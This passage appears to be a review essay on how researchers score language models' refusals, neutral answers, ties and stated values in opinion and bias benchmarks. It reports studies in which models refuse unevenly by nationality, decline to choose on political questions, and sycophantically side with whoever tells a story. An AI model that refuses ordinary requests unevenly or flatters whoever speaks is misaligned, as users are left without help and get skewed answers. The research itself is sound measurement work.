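Coding a refusal as an imaginary number puts it equally far from both sides, and as far from "neutral" as "agree" is. Reliability is 1 minus half the average distance between pairs of answers. Suppose a model refuses a question three times and answers "neutral" twice. Six of the ten possible pairs mix a refusal with a neutral answer, so the average distance is 0.3 and reliability is 0.85. If refusals were coded as 0, the same as "neutral", the model would seem perfectly reliable. The coding makes much less difference if the model refuses three times and strongly agrees twice. Reliability is then 0.66 with the imaginary number and 0.70 with 0.

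Placing refusals off the line avoids treating them as neutral, but the height of half a unit is arbitrary. At a full unit above the line, the model that alternates between refusing and "neutral" would have a reliability of 0.70 instead of 0.85. Researchers can't determine the right height from the data alone, because how different the two replies are depends on what the researchers want to know.

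Kour and colleagues score a refusal as 0 in another measure, the Non-Neutrality Index, which is the average absolute value of the answers. Keeping 0.5i would make a refusal count as just as opinionated as "agree", since its absolute value is 0.5. Zero makes sense if the index is meant to measure how often and how strongly a model takes sides. But the index then equals coverage times the average strength of the answers given, so it goes up whenever a model refuses less.

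This matters for one of the study's main questions, which is whether reasoning before answering makes models more neutral. GPT-4 Turbo's index rose from 0.43 to 0.57 when the prompt told it to reason first, but the GPT models also refused much less often, so the index could have risen without any opinion becoming stronger. With what seems to be the direct prompt, GPT-4 Turbo answered about 59 percent of the time, averaged over the subjects, so its answers had an average strength of about 0.43/0.59, or 0.72. By this rough calculation, if that strength stayed the same, answering 79 percent of the time would account for the whole increase.

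A chart of the models' average positions leaves out refusals. On abortion, GPT-4 Turbo scores −1.00, the most pro-choice score possible, based on the 9 percent of its answers that the chart calls "valid". Each of the 20 questions was asked five times, so that is nine answers out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo gave no malformed replies, so the other 91 must be refusals. Scoring them as 0 would change its average to −0.09.

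GPT-4 Turbo ranks as the most pro-choice of the ten models when refusals are left out and the least when they count as 0. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B never refused on abortion, so it scores −0.35 either way. IBM's Granite 3.2 8B answered 91 percent of the time and moves from fourth place to first when refusals count as 0. It seems wrong to rank GPT-4 Turbo first based on nine answers, but ranking it last because it rarely answers isn't much better. It answered only 9 percent of the time, so it probably shouldn't be in a ranking of positions at all.

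The instructions to the models also make the meaning of "Refused" unclear. In the prompt's worked example of a refusal, the options are "Yes", "No", "Unsure" and "No opinion", and the model picks "No opinion". In the version that asks for reasoning, the model's stated reason is that it lacks the information to decide, which is closer to suspended judgment than to declining the request. The scale separates refusals from neutral answers, but a model that follows the example may use "Refused" for several other kinds of no-view answer.

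### What a refusal filter removes

Similar arithmetic affects tests for prejudice, where a score of zero means no detected prejudice. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to or working with an American or a North Korean who had a current or past mental health problem. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. The other two models never refused. In a second set of prompts, about what help to give such people, Llama refused 58 of 60 times for North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans.

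Researchers who test models for bias often filter out refusals before scoring, because a reply like "I can't assist with that request" gives a scoring tool little to score. Here, that filter removes a large difference in treatment before anyone measures it.

Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored all the answers with seven tools. With the refusals left out, Bias-Lexicon, a list of biased terms, had scored answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as high as answers about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95. The models looked less biased against North Koreans because one model had so often refused to answer about them.

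A polite refusal rarely contains a biased term, so it usually scores zero, and the group with more refusals gets more zeros. Across all three models, 137 of 180 answers about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans were not refusals. If every refusal scored zero, including refusals would multiply each group's average by the share of its answers that were not refusals, and the ratio would fall from 2.16 to about 1.85. The actual drop was slightly smaller, probably because one of the refusals contained a term on the list.

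Judge models didn't solve the problem. Two of the four flagged nearly everything as biased. For the other two, adding the refusals lowered the ratio from 2.38 to 2.03 and from 4.96 to 3.78. One of these judges flagged a refusal as unequal service in 10 of 154 cases, but it also flagged refusals about Americans for the same reason. It evaluated one answer at a time, so it couldn't detect which group the model refused more often.

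Only HurtLex, a list of hurtful words, seemed to detect the difference. Its ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18 when the refusals were included. But the list contains the word "can", and the software splits "can't" into "can" and "t". With "can" removed from the list, the ratio was 0.77.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. Llama wrote 20 of its refusals about North Koreans with a curly apostrophe, and a filter that searched for "can't" with a straight one missed them. In the second set of prompts, this error would have reduced the ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

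All the refusals came from one small model, and the sanctions on North Korea, rather than the person's nationality, may have triggered them. The study therefore doesn't establish how common such gaps are, but it does show convincingly that they stay hidden when refusals are filtered out or scored as ordinary text. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias scores. They also recommend a separate count of responses that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer anyway. Such disclaimers were more common in answers about Americans (28 of 160) than in answers about North Koreans (8 of 137), the opposite of the pattern for refusals.

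### Keeping the answers apart

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew's polls in 2023, and the same year Esin Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA to compare models with people in different countries. Both of these early benchmarks took their answer options from existing surveys. Kour and colleagues present their own questions as an advance over both because every question has a neutral option as well as a refusal option. This is an advance, but any score that sets both answers to zero, as their Non-Neutrality Index does, fails to distinguish neutrality from refusal.

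In their study of Swedish writing tasks, Bruinsma and colleagues keep refusals separate more consistently. They exclude refusals when they measure a model's position. When they identify the kind of text a model usually writes on an issue, they count refusal as one of six kinds, alongside the five labels for direction.

They also record empty replies separately. Of 148,302 requests, 1,952 returned an empty reply. DeepSeek accounted for 1,720 of these, nearly all because it had reached its length limit. Scoring them as neutral would have made DeepSeek look more balanced, and counting them as refusals would have made it look more evasive.

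Refusals matter less in this study than the neutral label. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok refused three times and wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Scoring the texts from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against) gives a total of −34.

| Coding | Calculation | Grok's position |
|---|---|---|
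| Leave out refusals, as in the study | −34 / 74 | −0.46 |
| Score refusals as 0 | −34 / 77 | −0.44 |
| Leave out refusals and neutral texts | −34 / 49 | −0.69 |

The neutral label covers unclear texts as well as balanced essays. Leaving out balanced essays would be a mistake, but some of the 25 neutral texts may be unclear and not belong in the average. Checks by human coders could help settle this, but they were unfinished when the paper appeared.

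The neutral label also helps explain how GPT differs from the other models. On 77 of the 107 issues, most of its texts were labelled neutral. Its positions were the furthest from the other models', at 0.43 points on average, but it ranked the issues in a fairly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.77. Grok's positions were a bit closer to the others', at 0.35 points, but its average correlation with them was only 0.63. Shrinking all of a model's scores towards zero by the same proportion can change its distance from other models but not its correlation with them. So GPT seems mainly to take weaker positions than the others, while Grok seems to take different positions.

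Zeros cause a further problem when Bruinsma and colleagues compare the models with political parties. The parties' positions are all −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no neutral option. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be 1 point from every mild position and 2 points from every firm one. It would therefore be closest to the party with the largest number of mild positions, whatever that party's politics. In the actual results, the Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but no difference between parties remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

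Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) makes the models sound more alike than they are. DeepSeek is one of the five, but on 38 of the 107 issues most of its texts argued only in favour of the proposal. Some proposals lean left and others right, so a model can write one-sided texts on many issues and still end up about equally far from all the parties. GPT, by contrast, is in the middle because it mostly wrote balanced texts.

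The Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide, lets users distinguish neutrality from abstention themselves. They respond to political statements with "agree", "disagree", "neutral" or "skip this statement", and the program calculates how well they match each party. The version for Berlin's 2026 election still offers all four options. In the *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014), a calculation sheet from the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, the federal agency behind the guide, a party gets 2 points for giving the same answer as the user, 1 point if one is neutral and the other takes a side, and 0 for the opposite answer. Skipped statements drop out of the calculation, according to the agency's *Rechenmodell* (2022), and statements that the user marks as important count double.

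Suppose a user agrees with a party on three of ten statements, takes the opposite side on one, and has no view on the other six. If the party takes a side on those six and the user answers "neutral" to each, the party gets 12 of 20 points, a 60 percent match. If the user skips them instead, the party gets 6 of 8 points, or 75 percent. If the party is also neutral on those six, answering "neutral" gives a 90 percent match, because the user and the party hold the same position, while skipping still gives 75 percent.

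A benchmark could easily adopt this rule for language models, but the rule only works if the respondent uses the two options as intended. In the British survey about the European Commission and GM foods, many people without an opinion chose "neither" even when "don't know" was printed on the card.

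## What should be done with ties and "it depends" in paired comparisons?

"Equal" can usually count as a tie between two values, but "it depends" usually can't, because a model may give that answer about two values it ranks far apart. Most rankings of model values allow neither answer, and the main study that allows them leaves both out of its rankings.

### From choices to rankings

The simplest rankings use win rates. *Growth First, Care Second?* computes a win rate for each pairing of four broad values, including security and benevolence, and gives each value the average of its three rates. An average above 0.5 means the model tends to prefer that value. But dilemmas without a verdict lower the scores, as in the earlier example of honesty and loyalty, and enough of them can bring all four averages below 0.5.

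Win rates also don't account for how strong the opponents were. Elo ratings, which come from chess, give more credit for beating a highly rated opponent. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used these ratings to rank 16 values, including privacy, care and truthfulness. They gave models 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each, and had another model list the values that supported each action. In one dilemma, an AI system finds that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt promising trials for terminal patients. A choice counts as a win for every value behind the chosen action, so a value can also rise in the ranking because it often appears alongside a popular one.

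Other researchers fit a number to each option. *Utility Engineering*, the best-known study of this kind, fits utilities to 500 outcomes with the bell-curve formula given earlier. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but simpler. It gives each option a positive strength, and an option with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a + b).

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models' preferences among films, gives the usual argument for forcing a choice: training teaches models to hedge when someone asks for their judgment, and a choice between two options gets past the hedging. (Whether it gets through to a real view is a question for the next section.)

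But these methods also produce a ranking for a model with no preferences. Suppose a model chooses at random in every comparison, and each of 16 values appears in 150 comparisons. By chance, the top value would typically win about 57 percent of its comparisons and the bottom one about 43 percent. The ranking would still run from 1 to 16, as it would for a model with firm priorities.

*Utility Engineering* guards against this by checking that the utilities predict choices that the fit left out. Even so, some of its results are hard to interpret. One is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate this, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N lives from each country:

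U(N) = a ln N + b.

If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. A ratio of ten to one means that the difference in b is 2.3 times a. The difference may be large, or a may be small, meaning that the model's choices hardly respond to the number of lives. If a is small, a slight lean that the model showed only because it had to choose could produce a ratio of ten to one.

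In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without a middle, it again favoured some countries over others, so the hierarchy appeared here only when GPT-4o couldn't declare a tie. They averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so this isn't an exact replication. The "No preference" answers also don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, since a model that had merely learned to say so would answer the same way.

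### Sixteen values and two more options

Chiu and colleagues also compared models' choices in dilemmas with their answers to direct questions about values. To get a stated ranking, they asked 1,200 abstract questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold, covering every pair of values in both orders and five wordings. They compared this ranking with the one from the dilemmas using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

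*Mind the Gap* tested whether the forced format was part of the reason models appear not to act on the values they profess. It used 24 models, with the same 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas. In some runs, models could also answer that the two options were equal, or "it depends / I cannot decide".

Many models often chose these options. On the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers (the paper's term for both options together) ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent. Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "depends". In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly picked an action, but Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" about 70 percent of the time, and Mistral's 8B models gave neutral answers almost every time.

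| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 means the typical gap between a value's two ranks shrank from nearly six places to about three and a half. With only 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 could easily be chance, so the rise across many models is better evidence than the rise for this one. The researchers' explanation, which seems plausible, is that neutral answers filter out weak preferences, and the strong ones that remain also show up in the dilemmas.

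The answers a prompt allows also affect whether more capable models appear to act more consistently on their stated values. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had better-matched rankings in the middle set-up (a correlation of 0.58), but not when both parts forced a choice (−0.20) or when both allowed neutral answers (−0.04).

The researchers also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow the higher-ranked value whenever two conflicted. This didn't reliably improve the match, and for the Claude models it consistently made it worse. The stated ranking may not describe how these models decide, or a strict order of 16 values may be hard to follow when each action serves several of them.

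### Leaving the neutral answers out

*Mind the Gap* excludes neutral answers from both rankings because keeping them would create so many ties that there would be no full ranking to correlate. Nobody can rank the values of a model that always answers "it depends", but this is a better reason to report no ranking for that model than to build one from the few verdicts that remain.

The paper leaves out models with more than 99 percent neutral answers. A model at that limit would have given only 12 verdicts on the 1,200 abstract questions, an average of 1.5 per value, and 30 on the 3,000 dilemmas. Rankings based on so little data are mostly noise, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The drop in correlation in the third set-up may therefore be poor evidence about whether these models' words match their choices. The paper also calls the remaining choices a weak signal.

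The verdicts left after excluding neutral answers aren't a random sample, either. Suppose each value is compared ten times with each of 15 others, for 150 comparisons per value. The model picks a winner in only ten of truthfulness's comparisons, all against creativity, and truthfulness wins nine of them. It picks a winner in all of privacy's comparisons except the ten against truthfulness, and privacy wins 98 of the other 140. With neutral answers excluded, truthfulness has a win rate of 90 percent and privacy 70 percent. Truthfulness ranks higher, although the model never chose between the two and all of truthfulness's wins were against creativity.

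*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists the usual alternatives to dropping ties, which are to give each side half a win or a full win. With half wins, privacy scores 69 percent and truthfulness 53, so the order reverses. Half wins are a form of midpoint coding, so a value the model rarely decides about ends up near the middle, even if its few results are clear. That is right only if the model judged the options equal rather than declining to answer.

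*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* used simulations to test the effect of excluding undecided answers. Each simulated person gives weights to five features of the candidates for some benefit, such as a kidney. A learning program presents pairs of candidates and estimates the weights from the person's answers. With moderate indecision, the total error after 100 questions (out of a maximum of 2) was 0.34 when the program dropped undecided answers and 0.014 when it used them. With more indecision, the errors were 0.62 and 0.012.

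Undecided answers help so much because they show that the two sides nearly balance, or that neither matters much, whereas a preference shows only which side has more weight. The program even learned faster from people who could report indecision than from people who always chose and whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly (an error of 0.16).

The simulation's assumptions favor undecided answers, however. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately except for random noise, and the program was given the kind of rule that produced it. Real people may say they are undecided to save effort, as the paper acknowledges. A language model's "depends" may not follow any such rule.

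### Should "equal" and "depends" count as the same answer?

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* distinguishes two kinds of indecision by adding up the reasons for each option separately. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are large and nearly equal, the person is in conflict, as when it will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. Rating positive and negative feelings separately distinguishes weak feelings from ambivalence in much the same way.

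The learning program did almost equally well when people could report only "undecided", without saying whether they were indifferent or conflicted. This supports pooling indifference and conflict when estimating weights. But it doesn't justify pooling "equal" with "depends", because indifference and conflict both mean that neither side clearly outweighs the other, and a conditional answer doesn't have to mean that. A model might firmly put privacy first for medical records and truthfulness first for product defects, so it would be right to answer "it depends" when asked which matters more in general.

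*Mind the Gap* makes this harder to sort out because its "it depends / I cannot decide" option combines conditional positions with suspended judgment. Comparing answers to the abstract questions and the dilemmas helps somewhat, because a dilemma supplies many of the circumstances that an abstract question leaves out. A model with a conditional position should therefore be able to decide more often on the dilemmas. Mistral's 8B models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them, so a conditional position explains their answers poorly. A general habit of avoiding verdicts would explain them better.

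### A formula with room for ties

The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for ties. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson added a tie parameter, δ, which controls how common they are. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) gives the formulas, which for strengths a and b are

P(a wins) = a / (a + b + δ√(ab))

P(tie) = δ√(ab) / (a + b + δ√(ab)).

If the strengths are 4 and 1 and δ is 1, then √(ab) is 2 and the denominator is 7. The stronger option wins with probability 4/7, the weaker one wins with probability 1/7, and they tie with probability 2/7. Two options of equal strength would tie with probability 1/3. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, estimates δ together with the strengths by finding the values that make the observed results most probable.

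In Davidson's model, ties are most likely between items of equal strength, as *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) points out, and the results that aren't ties follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Rao and Kupper's older model, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares with Davidson's, also makes ties likely between items of similar strength.

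Researchers can use this property to check whether "depends" behaves like a tie. Let p be the stronger option's share of the decided comparisons. Dividing the probability of a tie by the probability of a verdict gives

odds of a tie = δ√(p(1 − p)).

The odds of a tie are 0.5δ for an evenly matched pair, 0.4δ when the stronger option wins 80 percent of the decided comparisons, and about 0.1δ when it wins 99 percent. A large δ allows many ties even between unequal options, but the odds should still be about four-fifths lower in the 99 percent case than for an evenly matched pair.

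Suppose privacy beats creativity in 99 percent of the decided comparisons, but the model answers "depends" as often for this pair as for evenly matched ones. Those answers can't be near-ties, so indifference is a poor explanation. This reasoning resembles the small-improvement argument, in which making one option better should break a true tie. *Mind the Gap* published its models' answers, so anyone could run this check.

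Davidson's formula shares the assumption behind counting a tie as half a win, because when every value meets every other equally often, its fitted strengths rank the values in the same order as wins plus half the ties. It therefore doesn't help with answers that don't fit that assumption. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, it also fitted real data worse than the simple rules for handling ties, which surprised the researchers.

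A better approach is to offer "equal", "it depends" and "I can't decide" as separate answers, and to count only "equal" as a tie. When a model answers "it depends", researchers can ask what it depends on, then repeat the comparison with those circumstances specified. If few comparisons produce a verdict even then, publishing the share of each answer for each pair is more informative than publishing a ranking.

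### Do models notice when nothing settles the answer?

Separate options help only if models use them correctly. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with questions about other people's preferences, where logic determines whether there is an answer. For example, someone might rank apples first, then bananas, cherries and dates. That ranking alone doesn't determine whether they would prefer a basket of apples and dates or one of bananas and cherries, because the first basket has both the best fruit and the worst.

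Hosseini and colleagues gave such questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which newer models have since overtaken. The models were much less accurate on undetermined questions than on matching questions that had an answer, and in several settings their accuracy was close to zero. In the basket questions, all four nearly always chose the basket with the single best item, even over one with 20 items, and rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. When they could write code, they built the assumption into the program and still got every such question wrong.

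Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks but caused new errors. When the models had only a partial list of someone's preferences, the option made Gemini better at identifying pairs of items that couldn't be compared. But Claude also chose it when the listed preferences implied an answer. A high rate of "can't tell" may therefore mean that a model correctly identifies undetermined questions, or that it picks the option too readily. Researchers can distinguish the two by including some questions that clearly have an answer.

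The preference for the best single item could also distort the results of forced choices about values. In the simulations described earlier, some people broke every deadlock in favour of their most important priority. The learning program overestimated the weight of that priority in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average, where the weights add up to 1. If language models break deadlocks between values in the same way, forced choices will exaggerate the lead of the top value, even if the ranking is right.

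Models don't always avoid a verdict when they can. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and, in one version, offered a third option such as flipping a coin. People often express indecision in such cases, but the models rarely did. The rates of "depends" in *Mind the Gap* were high, and the difference may be because a coin flip still decides who gets the kidney, while "it depends" postpones the decision. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, so developers can at least partly change the rate.

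### More than one ordering

Even a model that always picks a side may not have a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) forced seven open models to choose between pairs of items in four sets of 50: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They varied the wording and the order of the options. In the car dilemmas, the small model gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

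A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture can also look like a tie. If a model follows a ranking that firmly favours privacy over truthfulness half the time, and one that firmly favours the reverse the other half, its choices split 50–50. A fitted utility function would assign the two values equal utility, although the model was never indifferent between them.

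Chawla and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model with up to five rankings. Because models sometimes refuse to choose or say that they are picking at random, each ranking also has a probability α that the choice is a coin toss. Within one ranking, the probability that i beats j is

α/2 + (1 − α) × (the Bradley–Terry probability).

They then hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices for them. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, and the gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. On the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with about 2.6 for human answers.

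A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 also had about three rankings for city populations, though only one can be right. Two of them put Denver third among the 50 cities, and the main one put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The model could be confused in the same way about some moral dilemmas, where we have no data to show which ranking is mistaken.

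Their statistical test also rules out less than it seems to. It checks whether A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C, when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. Choices based on a single ranking pass this test if the random variation is the same for every item. But *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so its formula can fail the test even with a single ranking. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and hardly vary. Then B almost always beats C, but A beats C only about 75 percent of the time, which fails the test. But the formula can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

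The mixture doesn't explain every inconsistency either. The test showed significant violations for every model and task, but the fit produced only one ranking in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could also look like several rankings. They suggest checking whether the reasons a model writes down before choosing differ between rankings. If a model cites the patients' ages whenever it favours one side and their responsibilities whenever it favours the other, its 50–50 split is much more likely to be a conflict between two standards than a tie.

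## Is there a view behind a model's "no view"?

A model that gives no view on abortion may have a stable leaning that it withholds. It may have no leaning, in which case forcing it to choose creates one. Or it may lean in some contexts and not in others. None of these explanations fits every model and every question. Forced answers tend to predict which way a model's advice will lean, so they often reflect a real leaning. But many forced answers change with the wording, and at least one model picks sides firmly on public policy but shows no detectable lean toward those sides in its advice.

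The three explanations make different predictions:

| | Stable leaning, withheld | No leaning until forced | Leaning only in some contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Same side each time | Side varies, or follows a habit such as picking "A" | Same side while the context stays the same |
| Rewording | Same side | Side often changes | Same side, unless the new wording changes the context |
| Forced choice | Reveals the leaning | Creates an answer | Reveals the leaning for that context |
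| Later behaviour | Advice and other outputs lean the same way | No connection | Outputs lean the same way in similar contexts |

Repetition is the weakest evidence that a model has a view. Researchers often set a model to continue with the most likely text every time, and it will then repeat its answer even if it has no leaning.

The context explanation is the hardest to refute, because anyone can call a reworded question a new context. Researchers can test it only if they say beforehand which changes should affect the answer. For example, asking a model to play a priest might reasonably change its answer on abortion, but replacing the word "opinion" with "view" in the question shouldn't.

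### What would count as an attitude?

Ye and colleagues adopt a definition of attitude that includes an emotional evaluation of the object, and nobody knows how to check a language model for that. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) use a less demanding standard, by which a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They add that such states may only be what the philosopher David Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs, which help explain behaviour in some of the same ways as beliefs but need not be beliefs in the full human sense.

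An attitude of this kind has to predict something beyond the answer that revealed it, though it doesn't require inner experience. Suppose a model picks "legal" in a forced choice on abortion. If that answer reflects an attitude, the model should pick "legal" again when the question is reworded (stability). It should take a compatible side on a new case, such as whether pharmacies may send abortion pills by post (generalisation). The leaning should also show up in other outputs, such as advice to someone deciding how to vote in an abortion referendum (influence).

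Survey researchers look for much the same signs in people. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), nonattitudes don't predict behaviour, don't correlate with related attitudes, and don't stay the same over time.

Demanding perfect results from a model would be unfair, since people wouldn't achieve them either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower makes them less so. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude from such results that character explains less of what people do than we tend to think. It is therefore better to treat having an attitude as a matter of degree. Influence should probably count for more than stability, because a habit unrelated to the subject can also make answers stable.

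### How the question shapes the answer

The Political Compass Test asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements and has no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that ten of twelve earlier studies had used prompts that pressed models to pick one of the test's four answers. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never picked one, and even the most compliant model picked one only about three-quarters of the time.

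The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an answer. Only 6 percent refused, but 95 percent stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion. In 63 percent the model argued for both sides, and in 22 percent for only one. At least 17 of the 100 replies must therefore have disclaimed any opinion while arguing for one side, which might be a sign of a withheld leaning.

Under forced choice, small changes in wording could reverse a model's answer. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Across ten wordings it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. Yet both models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the test every time. A steady overall score therefore doesn't show that a model has a view on any particular statement.

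Röttger and colleagues also had the two models write short opinion pieces, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on a single statement. Coin tosses would have produced switches both ways, so the format itself seems to have pushed the answers, either towards agreement in the test or towards disagreement in the essays. (People have a similar tendency to agree with whatever a survey asserts, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts at around 10 percent.)

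Some of the apparent instability comes from how researchers read the answer. Santurkar and colleagues took it from the probability of each answer letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most likely letter with the text the model then wrote, using 414 of the same opinion questions. The two differed up to 66 percent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, and about 13 percent for the largest under its best prompt.

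In many of the mismatches, the letter probabilities favoured one option but the model refused to choose in its written answer. Other mismatches came from the prompt. When it included a sample question with the answer "C", the letter probabilities of the largest Llama 2 model favoured "C" about 85 percent of the time, though its written answers were spread much more evenly. For five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the letter probabilities when the researchers shuffled the options. Researchers who score a model by its letter probabilities can therefore attribute to it an opinion that it never expresses.

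*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changes in question design, such as adding a "don't know" option or removing the middle one, affect models as they affect people. None of the nine models showed the human pattern for all five kinds of change. All nine also changed their answers in response to typos and scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers.

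People who are unsure of their opinion are the most easily swayed by wording. Tjuatja and colleagues found no such pattern in models. When a model's 50 answers to the original question varied a lot, changing the question was unlikely to shift them significantly. Sensitivity to wording is therefore weaker evidence that a model has no opinion than that a person has none.

### Which answers hold still?

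All of those experiments used now-obsolete models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Later work has found more stable answers, though stability varies greatly with the question. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found models at least as consistent as its human participants, both across paraphrases and across questions on the same topic. But chat models were much less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks. Controversial topics are also where models most often give no view.

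In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model reversed its position on at least one topic after a simple paraphrase, and Mistral did so on 11. Reversals were relatively rare on topics where all the models agreed. The paper interprets shifting answers as a sign of weakly held positions, but the answers of a model with no position would shift too.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open-weight models in 14 languages. The larger models usually came out as left-libertarian in the basic set-up, but their positions changed considerably with the language of the test, especially on economics. Wording and answer format could also change them. A leaning that depends on the language might reflect what people write in that language, and would then be a fairly clear case of a leaning tied to context.

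The best evidence of stability comes from Triedman and Shmatikov's *MillStone* (2025). They took 107 American controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, wrote six neutral wordings of each question, and asked each version 15 times. Five models answered all the questions and four answered a subset of ten. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95 percent of the answers favoured the same side. This consistency is hard to explain if the models had no leaning and the wording decided the answer. A habit of favouring the "pro" side could account for part of it, however, since Llama 3.1 8B leaned that way on 79 percent of the issues.

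Claude Opus 4 refused to choose in 83 percent of its answers on gun control and 38 percent on abortion. These refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even when each side had the same number. Like Timoneda's pizza question, this shows that the model was able to choose, but not which side it would have favoured without the arguments, because they may have created the preference.

Arguments could change a model's position. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law only 7 percent of the time. An open-minded person might also change their mind, but few people with a settled opinion on the law would do so after reading one paragraph.

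Developers can also train a model to give more stable answers without improving its judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral questions. Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3 percent of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6 percent after. But when the model was given each side's account of a conflict in turn, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story about as often (44 percent of the time, compared with 45 before training). For instance, it might tell each of two quarrelling flatmates that the other was in the wrong. Simply adding arbitrary worked examples to the prompt reduced the effect of order to 4.3 percent but slightly increased agreement with the storyteller, to 49 percent.

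### Advice that leans

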